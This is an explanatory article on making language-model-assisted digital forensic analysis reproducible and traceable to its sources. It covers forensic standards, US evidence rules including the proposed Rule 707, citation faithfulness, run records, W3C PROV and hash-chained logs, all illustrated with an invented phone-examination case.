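# Making AI-assisted analysis reproducible and traceable to its sources

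## What forensic practice requires and how language models differ

Digital forensics is the recovery and examination of data from computers, phones, networks and other devices for use as evidence. *Digital Investigation Techniques* (Lyle, Guttman and colleagues, 2022), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the number of digital forensic laboratories in the United States at 11,000 or more. Auditors, corporate investigators and researchers do similar work on documents and data that may never reach a court.

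Some forensic examiners now use large language models, programs that generate text after training on very large amounts of it, to search evidence, explain unfamiliar files and draft findings. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Improving Digital Forensic Investigation*, Wickramasekara, Breitinger and Scanlon (2024) examined the phases of an investigation and concluded that models could make laboratories more efficient, given appropriate constraints. In forensic practice, a second examiner is expected to be able to repeat an analysis and trace each finding to the item it rests on. Language models can make this difficult because they can answer the same question differently each time and cite sources that do not support their statements.

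### How a digital examination runs

The examiner first acquires the data, usually by the procedure described in *Standards and best practices for digital forensics*, a teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. The examiner connects the device through a write blocker, which prevents copying from altering the device, and makes a complete duplicate, called the image. Software then computes a hash, a short value that changes if the data changes, for both the original and the image. Matching hashes show that the duplicate is exact, and anyone can recompute the hash later to check that the image is still the same.

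Phone extractions can be hard to repeat exactly because a running phone keeps writing to its own storage. Cuomo, D'Agostino and Ianulardo (2022), in *Mobile Forensics*, found that extractions sometimes no more than 15 minutes apart gave different hashes for some files. They judged that examiners can still extract a user's own photographs, messages and contacts repeatably. It is still safer to start any later analysis from the extraction and its hash than from the handset.

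An image is a long string of bits. A parser, a program that follows the known layout of a file system or database, turns it into files and rows that a person can read. The examiner then interprets these and writes a report of the steps taken, the evidence found and the conclusions.

Take an invented case. Police have seized a phone from a man named Reed, and the examiner has to establish whether its records show contact between Reed and another man, Novak, on 14 March 2025. The phone stores times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and Reed was in a country one hour ahead of it. The parser returns four rows that matter:

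| Item | Type | Stored time (UTC) | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-23 | Contact | – | "Novak", number ending 4471 |
| K-88 | Call | 14 March 2025, 17:32 | Incoming from number ending 4471, 95 seconds |
| M-412 | Message | 14 March 2025, 18:05 | Incoming from number ending 4471: "Ten minutes away" |
| M-415 | Message | 14 March 2025, 23:40 | Outgoing to number ending 4471: "Home now" |

Each row is an evidence item, which is one identified record, file or passage, fixed by a hash, that an examiner can cite for a finding. Anything beyond the contents of the rows is interpretation. Neither the call nor the messages contain Novak's name, which comes from C-23. M-415 has a 14 March timestamp, but by Reed's clock he sent it at 00:40 on 15 March. An examiner who reports one call and one message on 14 March has used C-23 to identify Novak and Reed's clock to date M-415, and the report has to show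 both inferences.

### The four requirements of ISO/IEC 27037

The international standard ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), covers the early stages of this work. It requires the handling of evidence to be auditable, justifiable, repeatable and reproducible.

Auditability means examiners document their actions, methods and tools thoroughly enough for someone else to inspect the work. Justifiability means they can explain and defend what they did. These definitions follow *Elevating digital forensics* by Parthemore, a former police examiner who works for Cellebrite, which sells phone-extraction tools.

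ISO/IEC define repeatability as getting the same test results in the same testing environment (same computer, hard drive, mode of operation), and reproducibility as getting them in a different environment, with a different computer, hard drive or operator. NIST's older wording, which *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) applies to digital evidence, specifies the conditions more strictly. Repeatability requires the same method, identical test items, and the same laboratory, operator and equipment within a short time. Reproducibility keeps the method and the items the same and changes everything else. NIST also treats both as kinds of precision, which is how closely results agree. Because results can agree more or less closely, this wording allows for a measured spread, which "the same test results" does not obviously do.

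Under these definitions, the analysis of Reed's phone is repeatable if the same examiner, using the same method, system and evidence, gets the same result again. It is reproducible if a different examiner using different equipment gets the same result from the same evidence. UNODC quotes a similar principle from police chiefs in the United Kingdom, that an independent third party should be able to examine the processes and "achieve the same result".

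ISO/IEC state that 27037 does not extend to the analysis of evidence, the stage at which a language model is most useful, although Parthemore presents it as a framework for analysis and presentation too. The companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the analysis and interpretation of digital evidence* (2016), or 27042, covers analysis. Like 27037, it addresses repeatability and reproducibility, and it calls for records that are full enough for independent scrutiny. Under 27042, where several methods could apply, investigators should justify their choice and show how it is equivalent to a process that other investigators use. Hilgert, Jakobs and colleagues argue in *Chances and Challenges of the Model Context Protocol in Digital Forensics* (2025) that, for a language model, such records must include the input data, the model version, the prompts and the outputs.

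Conventional software meets the demand for the same result almost trivially. Ismail and Zainol Ariffin (2025), in *The admissibility of digital evidence from open-source forensic tools*, ran the commercial tool FTK three times on one USB drive. Every run produced an image with the same hashes and extracted the same 175 items, 126,489,439 bytes in all. Forensic MagiCube, a different commercial product with its own hardware, also extracted 175. (The paper prints the same hashes again for the drive after formatting. That is almost certainly a copying slip, since formatting rewrites part of the drive.)

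A parser's code is deterministic, so it produces the same rows from the same bytes every time. If it makes an error, it repeats that error every time. Lyle and colleagues warn that a faulty parser may fail to show all the files on a disk. They add that two human examiners may search in different ways and find different subsets of the relevant information. Human interpretation has never been as repeatable as a parser, which matters when deciding whether to hold a model to that standard.

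### How a language model produces an answer

Suppose the examiner now gives the four rows to a language model and asks whether they show contact between Reed and Novak on 14 March 2025. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, according to Sharma, Ghawaly and colleagues (2025), in *ForensicLLM*. The model then computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, given all the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

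*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

Here *zᵢ* is the score of token *i*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much high-scoring tokens dominate. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer ends.

Suppose the answer so far is "At 18:32 Novak", and only three continuations have any real chance: "called" with a score of 2, "phoned" with 1.5 and "messaged" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 57%, 35% and 8%. At 0.5, they are about 72%, 27% and 1%. At zero the formula is undefined, so the software always takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. Drawing "phoned" instead of "called" doesn't change the finding, but drawing "messaged" makes it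 false. Because every token feeds into the calculation of the ones after it, the rest of the answer may well build on the mistake.

The random draws come from a generator that starts from a number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same series of draws. Outputs can still vary with a fixed seed or a temperature of zero, because the scores themselves can shift slightly between runs. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that openly available models can give inconsistent outputs even with both settings in place. Companies also change the systems behind their commercial services without announcing it. *Guidelines* treats temperature zero as one of several measures, alongside fixed seeds and an archive of the raw outputs.

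### Three meanings of "the same result"

A hash comparison has only one definition of "the same", but a language model's output can match earlier output in its exact text, in its findings, or in how often each finding appears over many runs.

The strictest reading of reproducibility requires identical text, and a project can meet that standard in some steps but not in others. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), language models turned written theories into programs, and ordinary code then ran and analysed the programs. The researchers executed every sample twice in fresh processes, and all 640 pairs of results agreed byte for byte. However, nobody could replay bit for bit the step in which the models wrote the programs.

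Most examiners would accept the same findings in different words. "Novak called at 18:32 and sent a message at 19:05" and "There was a call from Novak at 18:32, then a message at 19:05" are equivalent for any forensic purpose. This reading of reproducibility is also the closest to Parthemore's, in which another expert should reach the same evidentiary conclusion.

Reproducibility is hard to check by machine. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes that AI agents commit to full, statistical or no reproducibility, and tests the statistical kind by matching characters between the original output and a replay. The required score is 0.98 for agents that write code, but the paper lowers it to 0.10 for prose because paraphrase changes so many characters. Outputs from different companies' models matched each other at 0.114 on average. That is above the threshold for prose, although the paper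 describes it as well below, so another company's model would on average pass as a faithful replay.

Comparing the meanings of answers is more promising. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) puts each question to a model 30 times, compares all 435 pairs of answers for meaning, and averages the similarities. A common method is to convert each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and take the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. An examiner should still be wary of a high average, because "Novak called on 14 March" and "Novak called on 15 March" would probably score as near-duplicates, although they give opposite answers to the question in Reed's case. The paper also uses "reproducibility" to mean the similarity of answers when the question is reworded in five ways, which involves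 no second examiner or different equipment.

In the loosest sense, an analysis is reproducible if repeated runs give the same spread of findings. Suppose the examiner asks the model the same question 100 times. In 80 runs it lists the call and the first message, and in 20 it adds M-415 because it mistook the stored time for local time. A colleague's 100 runs split 78 to 22. Individual answers differ, but the two distributions are nearly the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that for many scientific and safety questions, a matching distribution matters more than identical text because the questions are about rates, such as how often a system fails.

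That is a good argument when someone is evaluating a tool, but the examiner of Reed's phone needs the one correct list of contacts for one phone on one date. A stable split of 80 to 20 helps to show how little the examiner can rely on a single run, but it does not make the longer list acceptable. Identical text would not be enough either, because a model could wrongly include M-415 in every run, word for word.

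### Correct claims, supported claims and faithful citations

Four rows fit easily into a question, but a whole extraction often does not. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the material for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. Sharma and colleagues built such a system from 1,082 research papers on digital forensics. They cut the papers into chunks of around 2,000 characters, labelled each chunk with the paper's authors and title, and converted it into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings had vectors close together. For each question, the software fetched the ten most similar chunks.

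Since every passage arrives with a label, the model can cite the passage by putting that label in its answer. But it generates the label token by token, like the rest of its text, and nothing in the basic procedure checks that the citation is right. ForensicLLM, which Sharma and colleagues trained on questions, retrieved chunks and answers with their sources, attributed its sources accurately 86.6% of the time. It is a small model by current standards, and the test concerned research papers rather than case records. An examiner needs more than the name of the right paper, because the paper may not support the sentence that cites it.

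A claim is correct if it is true. It is supported if a reader of the cited source would agree that the source states or implies it. A citation is faithful if the model used the cited source in producing the claim. Each of these can fail while the others hold. The sentence "Novak called Reed on 14 March", a claim about Reed's phone that cites K-88 and C-23, is enough to show this.

Suppose first that the phone's clock was a day slow, so the call took place on 15 March. The sentence is then false, even though the model used both rows and anyone who reads them will accept it.

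Suppose instead that the clock is right and the model cites only K-88. The claim is then unsupported, even though it is true and the model did use K-88, because K-88 contains only a number ending in 4471 and a reader needs the contact entry to link that number to Novak.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to detect from outside the model. If both citations were restored but the examiner's question mentioned that Novak had admitted making the call, the model might copy the claim from the question and add the two labels afterwards. The sentence would be true, the rows would support it, and a colleague who looked them up would find nothing wrong. Yet the model could have produced the same sentence even if K-88 had recorded a different caller. The citations would then misrepresent the finding's provenance, which is the path from the evidence item through each processing step to the conclusion.

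## What a court will ask about an AI-assisted finding

If Reed's case reaches a US federal court, the examiner will probably testify as an expert witness, someone the judge allows to give opinions because of specialised knowledge. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs that testimony, whether or not the expert used a language model. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) treats this as settled. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to these rules. Since 2023 it has been working on the separate problem of AI output that a party puts before a jury with no expert to answer for it.

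### The four requirements of Rule 702

The judge applies Rule 702 before the jury hears an expert's opinion. The party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not meets four requirements. A 2023 amendment wrote that standard into the rule because, as Furman explains, many courts had been leaving those requirements for the jury to weigh.

Under 702(a), the expert's specialised knowledge must help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. Jurors can read the four rows from Reed's phone themselves. The examiner helps by converting UTC to Reed's local time and using the contact entry to link the number to Novak. An examiner who can only repeat the model's answer gives the jury very little help.

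Rule 702(b) requires sufficient facts or data. Suppose the phone held 40,000 messages and a search tool passed ten of them to the model. The answer "one call and one message" then describes only what the model received, and the phone may contain much more. The examiner needs a record of that input and some reason to think the search did not miss anything important.

Rule 702(c) also requires the testimony to come from reliable principles and methods. An expert can explain why a parser turned a particular string of bytes into a particular row, but cannot give a comparable explanation of how a language model gets from the rows to its answer. The case for the model's reliability therefore has to rest mostly on tests of how often it is right.

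Finally, 702(d) requires a reliable application of the method to the facts of the case. A model with excellent test results may still have mistaken 23:40 for Reed's local time. The examiner can check this by opening each cited row and redoing the conversion by hand, so that the opinion rests on the rows themselves. But that only works for things the model found. An examiner who wants to testify that there was no other contact that day has no row to open, and must either search the phone by other means or show how often the system misses things.

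### The Daubert factors

Federal courts judge whether a method is reliable by drawing on five factors the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether experts could testify that an anti-nausea drug caused birth defects. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the approach to technical experts and left judges free to decide which factors suit the case.

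| Factor | Question about the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Testing | Has anyone run this system on phones whose contacts they already knew? |
| Error rate | How often does it miss a contact or report one that never happened? |
| Standards | Does a written procedure fix the model version, prompt, settings and checks? |
| Peer review | Have other specialists examined the method in print? |
| General acceptance | Do digital examiners accept the method for this kind of task? |

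Results from elsewhere are a poor substitute for testing the system on the task at hand. A high score on general questions is weak evidence of how well a model reads phone timestamps, and if a company changes the model behind its service, the examiner's test results may describe a system that no longer exists. The same limit applies to peer review. Sharma and colleagues published their tests of ForensicLLM, but those tests did not use case records. Wickramasekara and colleagues express qualified optimism, but that is far from agreement across the profession that model output is sound evidence.

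The examiner should also report separate error rates for false and missed contacts, because a single rate doesn't show how often each occurs. A false contact may help to convict Reed, and a missed one may deprive him of an alibi.

None of the five factors requires a method to give identical output every time. Many laboratory measurements vary, and experts report them with a margin of error. But variation in a model's findings is relevant to the error rate. If one run includes M-415 in the list for 14 March and the next leaves it out, at least one of the lists is wrong.

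### Matter of Weber

New York's state courts use the older *Frye* test, which depends mainly on whether a method is generally accepted. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a court in Saratoga County heard a claim that a trustee had caused losses by keeping a property too long. An expert witness had used Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to check a damages calculation. The expert could not recall the prompt, identify the sources Copilot had relied on or explain how it had produced its output.

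The court tested Copilot itself by asking it, on three computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular index fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. The answers were roughly $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000. The court accepted that the differences were small but said that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question. It held that lawyers have a duty to disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing first.

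*Weber* is a trial-level decision and does not bind other courts. The court's experiment was very limited, since three matching answers could all have been wrong. The answers differed by only about 0.3%, which might be tolerable in a damages estimate if someone had measured the spread properly and disclosed it. The expert's missing prompt was arguably the more serious failure, because without it nobody could repeat the expert's check. A spreadsheet containing the fund's returns would have avoided both problems.

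### The first draft of Rule 707

Rule 702 governs testimony by a witness who is qualified as an expert. Suppose the prosecution calls a police officer who typed a question about Reed's phone into a chatbot and printed the answer. The officer offers no opinion and may know nothing about how the system works. In the committee's view, Rule 702 does not clearly apply.

Rule 902(13), which covers authenticity, lets a party use a written certificate to establish that a record came from a particular computer process. This proves that a printout is a genuine output of the chatbot, but it doesn't prove that the output is right.

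The committee responded by drafting a new Rule 707, which it released for public comment in August 2025. As Law360 reported, the draft covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702(a) to (d). The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

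The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it.

Much of the criticism concerned its breadth. Read literally, "machine-generated" could cover emails, faxes and ordinary phone extractions. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, suggested a more useful boundary at the committee's meeting on 7 May 2026. Owens said that an extraction that simply mirrors a phone may need no expert, but if someone feeds the extracted data into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships, the result is an opinion and should face a different test. Under that approach, the rule would cover the model's conclusion that Reed and Novak were in contact, but not the four rows from Reed's phone.

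### The redraft of May 2026

The committee considered three new versions. One required an expert to establish that the evidence was reliable enough to admit. Another also required an expert at trial, whom the other side could cross-examine. Members preferred a compromise under which the proponent would "ordinarily" have to provide an expert, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

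The preferred version replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", as defined in a 2020 statute. It also spelled out the four tests instead of referring to Rule 702, and required reasonable notice to the other side. It replaced the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts that a court may accept without proof, as courts already do with distances from Google Maps.

A draft Committee Note, the commentary that accompanies a federal rule, set out what a judge would usually consider, including what the system keeps, what it deletes and "whether the output can be reproduced or audited". For Reed's phone, a judge could ask for the exact prompt, the rows the model received and its full answer. If the provider deletes these after a month and the examiner kept no copy, there may be nothing left to inspect by trial.

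The Note's phrase "reproduced or audited" leaves room for a system that never gives the same text twice, provided that another examiner can inspect what it did. The Note does not define "reproduced", so a court would still have to decide whether it means the same words, the same findings or the same spread of findings over many runs.

The other items concern the quality of the inputs and training data, validation in circumstances similar to the case, evaluation by people independent of the developer, and disclosure to the opposing party. The benchmark for disclosure is what a human expert would have to reveal. The Note also raises whether outsiders can get access to test the system, for example through research licences. This could be difficult for an examiner who used a commercial model that its developer has since withdrawn.

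If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the Note advises judges to find in most cases that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The exception is when an expert can describe how the developers trained the system and use validation studies to show a low error rate. For language models, this exception would probably matter more than the general rule.

The Note also describes how an opponent might attack AI evidence after a judge admits it, including by showing "prior inconsistencies". An examiner who ran the question 100 times and got two different lists of contacts would give the defence material for that attack. The examiner should still keep the runs, because the defence may be able to repeat the question itself, and an expert who has measured the disagreement can at least explain it.

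### The dispute over whether a rule is needed

The American College of Trial Lawyers supports proposed FRE 707, arguing in *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Owens reported that federal defenders are seeing it too.

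The Department of Justice disagreed, arguing that Rule 702 already covers such evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also called the proposed rule redundant.

The redundancy argument is hard to accept in full because Rule 702 regulates what a qualified expert may say, and the police officer with the printout does not claim to be one. Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the committee that a judge could currently admit an analytical conclusion from phone-examination software through an ordinary witness, with no scrutiny under Rule 702. The Justice Department's better argument is that judges can already use their general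 powers over how parties present evidence to insist on an expert, so the gap in the rule's text may cause little trouble in practice.

Some opponents feared that a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert would look like permission to do without one. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the first draft, despite its laudable aims, would let in more unreliable testimony. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes Roth's reply: "the status quo already allows this." Roth is right about the existing rules, but the critics had a point about incentives. The redraft partly addresses it with a presumption in favour of an expert.

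Others wanted the presumption to be absolute, because an expert, unlike a printout, can be cross-examined about how the system works and where it fails. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, thought that unbiased studies and validation tests might sometimes be enough, and more often as the technology develops.

Validation studies can provide good evidence that a method works in general, but much weaker evidence that someone used it properly on Reed's phone. A study of 1,000 other phones cannot show that the operator supplied all the relevant messages or the right time zone. The redraft would also allow "other proof" of proper use, but a judge would need case-specific records in addition to the studies. Someone would probably have to explain those records, and would be acting much like an expert in doing so.

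There was also a dispute about whether to borrow Rule 702 at all. A submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) urged the committee to write standards specifically for machine opinions, so that readers would not have to adapt language written for human experts. Capra objected that the same output would then face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

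### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) includes part of the abstract of a forthcoming article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University. Bellin thinks existing rules are mostly adequate for AI, since experts must show that their tools are reliable. The exception is a non-expert who reports what a system concluded. For example, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Bellin would fill this gap with the law of hearsay.

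Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove what the statement asserts. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, largely because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made it. If AI output counted as hearsay, the officer's testimony would normally be inadmissible. The examiner could use the output, because Rule 703 lets experts rely on inadmissible hearsay of a kind that others in their field would reasonably rely on. The examiner's opinion would still have to satisfy Rule 702.

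AI output is hard to treat as hearsay because the federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts. The committee also considers hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI process. But the same reasoning can also support excluding AI output, since courts exclude hearsay when they cannot test the speaker, and a chatbot's printout is at least as hard to test.

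### What happened to Rule 707

In May 2026 the committee agreed that its changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment, but decided not to start one. It chose instead to ask technologists and lawyers about the redraft in the autumn, along with a separate draft on deepfakes, which concerns whether evidence is genuine. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. The judiciary's next set of proposed amendments, published in August and listed in U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), included Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not 707.

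The committee scheduled its autumn meeting for 15 October in Boston. A symposium planned for that month was to consider whether the two AI rules were necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from Lawyers for Civil Justice. The rulemaking effort seems to be losing momentum. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes disagreements over the burden on litigators, its slow pace and how to define AI, and reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

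An expert who used a model, like the examiner of Reed's phone, must satisfy Rule 702 whatever happens to Rule 707. The draft Note has no legal force, but opposing lawyers can already ask an expert every question in it. Proskauer advises litigators to have validation and explainability materials ready in any case.

### England and Wales and the European Union

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. In 1999, Parliament repealed a requirement to prove this in criminal cases. The presumption drew heavy criticism after the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers using figures from Horizon, its faulty accounting system. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the law.

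The presumption is of little use in assessing a language model, because a model that wrongly includes M-415 in 20 of 100 runs may be working as its developers built it.

Other English rules are closer to Rule 702. The Criminal Practice Directions tell judges to consider whether an expert has taken proper account of the precision or margin of uncertainty of any results. Since October 2023, a statutory code from the Forensic Science Regulator has required providers of many forensic services to validate their methods. A court may take into account a failure to follow the code.

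The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates the tools themselves. It classes as high-risk the systems that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases, and those that help judges research and interpret facts and law. A tool that only lists calls and messages might fall outside these categories, since the Act makes exceptions for some narrow or preparatory tasks. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these.

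The Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, and the organisations using them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. A criminal case can easily take longer than that to reach trial, so an examiner who keeps logs only for the minimum period could comply with the Act and still have no logs to show the court.

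## Freezing the evidence and recording every run

A second examiner who checks the finding about Reed and Novak two years later will need the evidence as the model received it and a record of what happened in each run. The first examiner has to save both during the analysis, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

### Fixing the evidence

Hashing the phone extraction is only the start, because the model receives rows that a parser produced from it. Often, other software has also exported those rows as text, dropped some columns or cut long messages into chunks. Each step creates a new file, which the examiner should also hash and keep. Otherwise a colleague with a newer parser could unknowingly give the model slightly different rows.

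Each row also needs a stable identifier. Labels such as K-88 work if the examiner assigns them once and keeps the list. Software can instead derive the identifier from the record's location, so that anyone who starts from the same phone gets the same label. Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, use this formula:

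*identifier* = first 8 characters of SHA-256(*device ID* + *file path* + *database name*) + "_" + *table* + "_" + *row number*

SHA-256 is a standard hash function that outputs 64 characters. In the paper's example, row 42 of the "messages" table in a phone's WhatsApp database gets the identifier 788492af_messages_42. The model receives this identifier with the row, and anything it extracts from the row keeps the identifier.

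Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion values. On a phone with 2,864 databases, like the one in the study, the chance that any two share a value is about 1 in 1,000. Across 100 such phones, the expected number of matching pairs is nine or ten. Two rows would get the same identifier only if their table names and row numbers also matched, but keeping all 64 characters removes the problem with almost no downside.

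A more serious weakness is that the hash covers a row's location but not its contents. If someone changed the caller's number in K-88, the row's identifier would stay the same. Row numbers can also shift if a newer parser recovers a deleted message that the old one missed. The examiner can guard against both problems by storing a hash of the database file and a hash of the row's contents next to each identifier. The software must then write every row in the same format, because "17:32" and "17:32:00" have different hashes.

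### How the identifiers worked on one phone

Khatiwala and colleagues tested their method on a 13 GB image of a Samsung Galaxy Note 10 from forensic competitions that Cellebrite ran in 2021 and 2022. The competitions came with solutions, so the researchers had known answers. The image held 61 applications and 5,870 database tables. Software converted the tables to text and sampled every sixth row. OpenAI's GPT-4 extracted names, email addresses, times and other items from those rows, and scored its confidence in each item from 1 to 10.

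The researchers processed 2,000 rows. GPT-4 extracted 42 items, of which 40 were correct (95.2%). Merging items with the same identifier gave 26 records, 24 of them correct (92.3%). Of the 72 links in the final graph, such as one between an email address and an application, 68 were correct (94.4%).

These results are encouraging, but the test was very small. If the 42 items were a random sample, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 99%. The paper also reports that the method found 100% of the relevant items, but the researchers calculated this figure by assuming that it had missed nothing. That assumption is hard to accept for the whole phone because the model saw at most a sixth of the rows.

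Every extracted item kept its identifier, which the paper scores as 100% adherence to the chain of custody. But the wrong links also had valid identifiers. In one, the model linked an email address to Twitter although no log supported this. Readers can use an identifier to find the right row, but they still have to judge whether the row supports the claim.

One of the paper's examples shows why the original row and its hash are worth keeping, since without them readers can only guess whether the model or the paper made an error. The paper prints a Snapchat row containing the address heisenbergercarro@gmail.com, followed by GPT-4's extracted version, heisenbergcarro@gmail.com, with a confidence of 10. It looks as if the model altered a suspect's email address, but the byte before the address in the row is 19 in hexadecimal, or 25 in decimal, which is probably the length of the text that follows.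 The shorter address has 25 characters and the longer one has 27, so the model was probably right and the paper misprinted the row.

### What a run record contains

A run record stores the inputs, model identity, settings, tool calls and output of one use of the model. For one run on Reed's phone, it might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and time | R-7, 3 September 2025, 09:14:05 to 09:14:11 UTC |
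| Operator | D. Hale |
| Evidence | Phone extraction, SHA-256 4be1…; parser output, SHA-256 90c7… |
| Model | Weight file, SHA-256 e52a… |
| System prompt | "Answer only from the rows supplied. Cite an item for every statement." |
| User prompt | "Do these rows show contact between Reed and Novak on 14 March 2025, Reed's time? Reed was one hour ahead of UTC." |
| Settings | Temperature 0, seed 11, limit of 500 tokens |
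| Retrieved passages | C-23, K-88, M-412 and M-415, in that order, with full text and row hashes |
| Tool calls and results | Time converter: 17:32 to 18:32; 18:05 to 19:05; 23:40 to 00:40 on 15 March |
| Full output | "Yes. Novak called at 18:32 (K-88, C-23) and sent a message at 19:05 (M-412, C-23)." |
| Software | Ollama 0.11.8, parser 4.2, search tool 1.3, time converter 1.0 |

The system prompt is the standing instruction that software places before the user's question. Commercial forensic tools may add one that the examiner never sees, so the examiner should ask the vendor for that prompt or for a log of the full text sent to the model.

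The record should include the retrieved passages themselves, in order, because a later search may return different ones. A note that the model "searched the messages" would be almost useless. The record should also include tool calls. Here they show that ordinary code converted the times, so a colleague can check the conversion without running the model. Similarly, if the model writes a database query, anyone can rerun the recorded query.

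The examiner should also keep runs that failed or gave an unwanted answer. If R-6 wrongly included M-415 and the file contains only R-7, a reader would think the model had given one clear answer.

### Linking the records with W3C PROV

Each run record describes one step, but a reader also needs to know how the steps connect. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a common vocabulary for describing these connections. It has three basic categories. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a row or an answer. An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as parsing or a model run. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity or entity.

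In Reed's case, the parsing activity used the extraction and generated K-88. Run R-7 used K-88, the other rows, the prompts and the weight file, and generated the answer. Hale's review used the answer and the rows, and generated the finding. Hale is the agent for both the run and the review. A reader can follow these links from the finding back to the phone.

In a PROV record, it is more useful to list the model's weight file as an entity with a hash and the person who ran it as the agent, because only a person can answer for the finding in court. PROV also allows software agents, so an examiner could list the model as one.

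PROV also distinguishes "used" from "was derived from", because an output isn't necessarily derived from everything the run used. R-7 used K-88 because software included that row in the model's input, but the log is not proof that the model relied on it when writing "Novak called at 18:32".

### Detecting later changes with a hash chain

Anyone who can edit a run record can also make it more flattering. A hash-chained log makes this harder by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

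*hₙ* = SHA-256(*hₙ₋₁* + *rₙ*)

Here *rₙ* is the full text of record *n* and *hₙ₋₁* is the hash of the previous entry. Suppose R-6 wrongly listed M-415 as a contact on 14 March, and someone later deletes M-415 from the stored answer so that all the runs agree.

| Entry | Hash stored on the day | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| R-6 | a41c… | 5d90… |
| R-7 | 7be2… | c318… |
| R-8 | 19f6… | 82ad… |

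A colleague who recomputes the hash of R-6 gets 5d90, which does not match the stored a41c. The editor could replace the stored hash with 5d90 so that R-6 passes. But R-7's stored hash, 7be2, depends on a41c, so recomputing it now gives c318. To hide the edit, the editor must replace every hash from R-6 to the end of the log.

Someone with full control of the log can do that in seconds, and the result will be consistent. The change can be detected only if a copy of the original final hash, 19f6, is kept where that person cannot reach it. Hale could send the final hash to the opposing lawyer or an independent timestamping service at the end of each day. Checking the log against that copy would also show whether anyone had later removed entries from the end, which the chain cannot show by itself.

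A hash chain can reveal changes only to the entries it contains. If Hale runs the question ten times and logs only the best answer, the chain will still verify, but it will omit the other nine runs. The software should therefore number each run and write an entry before it sends the prompt, so that an abandoned run appears in the log as an entry without an answer.

### Hosted models

Hale could hash the weight file because the model ran on a local computer. Customers of a hosted service send their text to the provider's computers and never receive the weights, so they have to rely on a version name.

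Some model names are reassigned to newer versions. In 2024, OpenAI's "gpt-4o" referred first to a version from May and later to one from August, although customers could request either by its date. Khatiwala and colleagues print their full prompt but identify their model only as GPT-4, a name that has covered several versions, so another researcher following their method could not be sure of using the same model.

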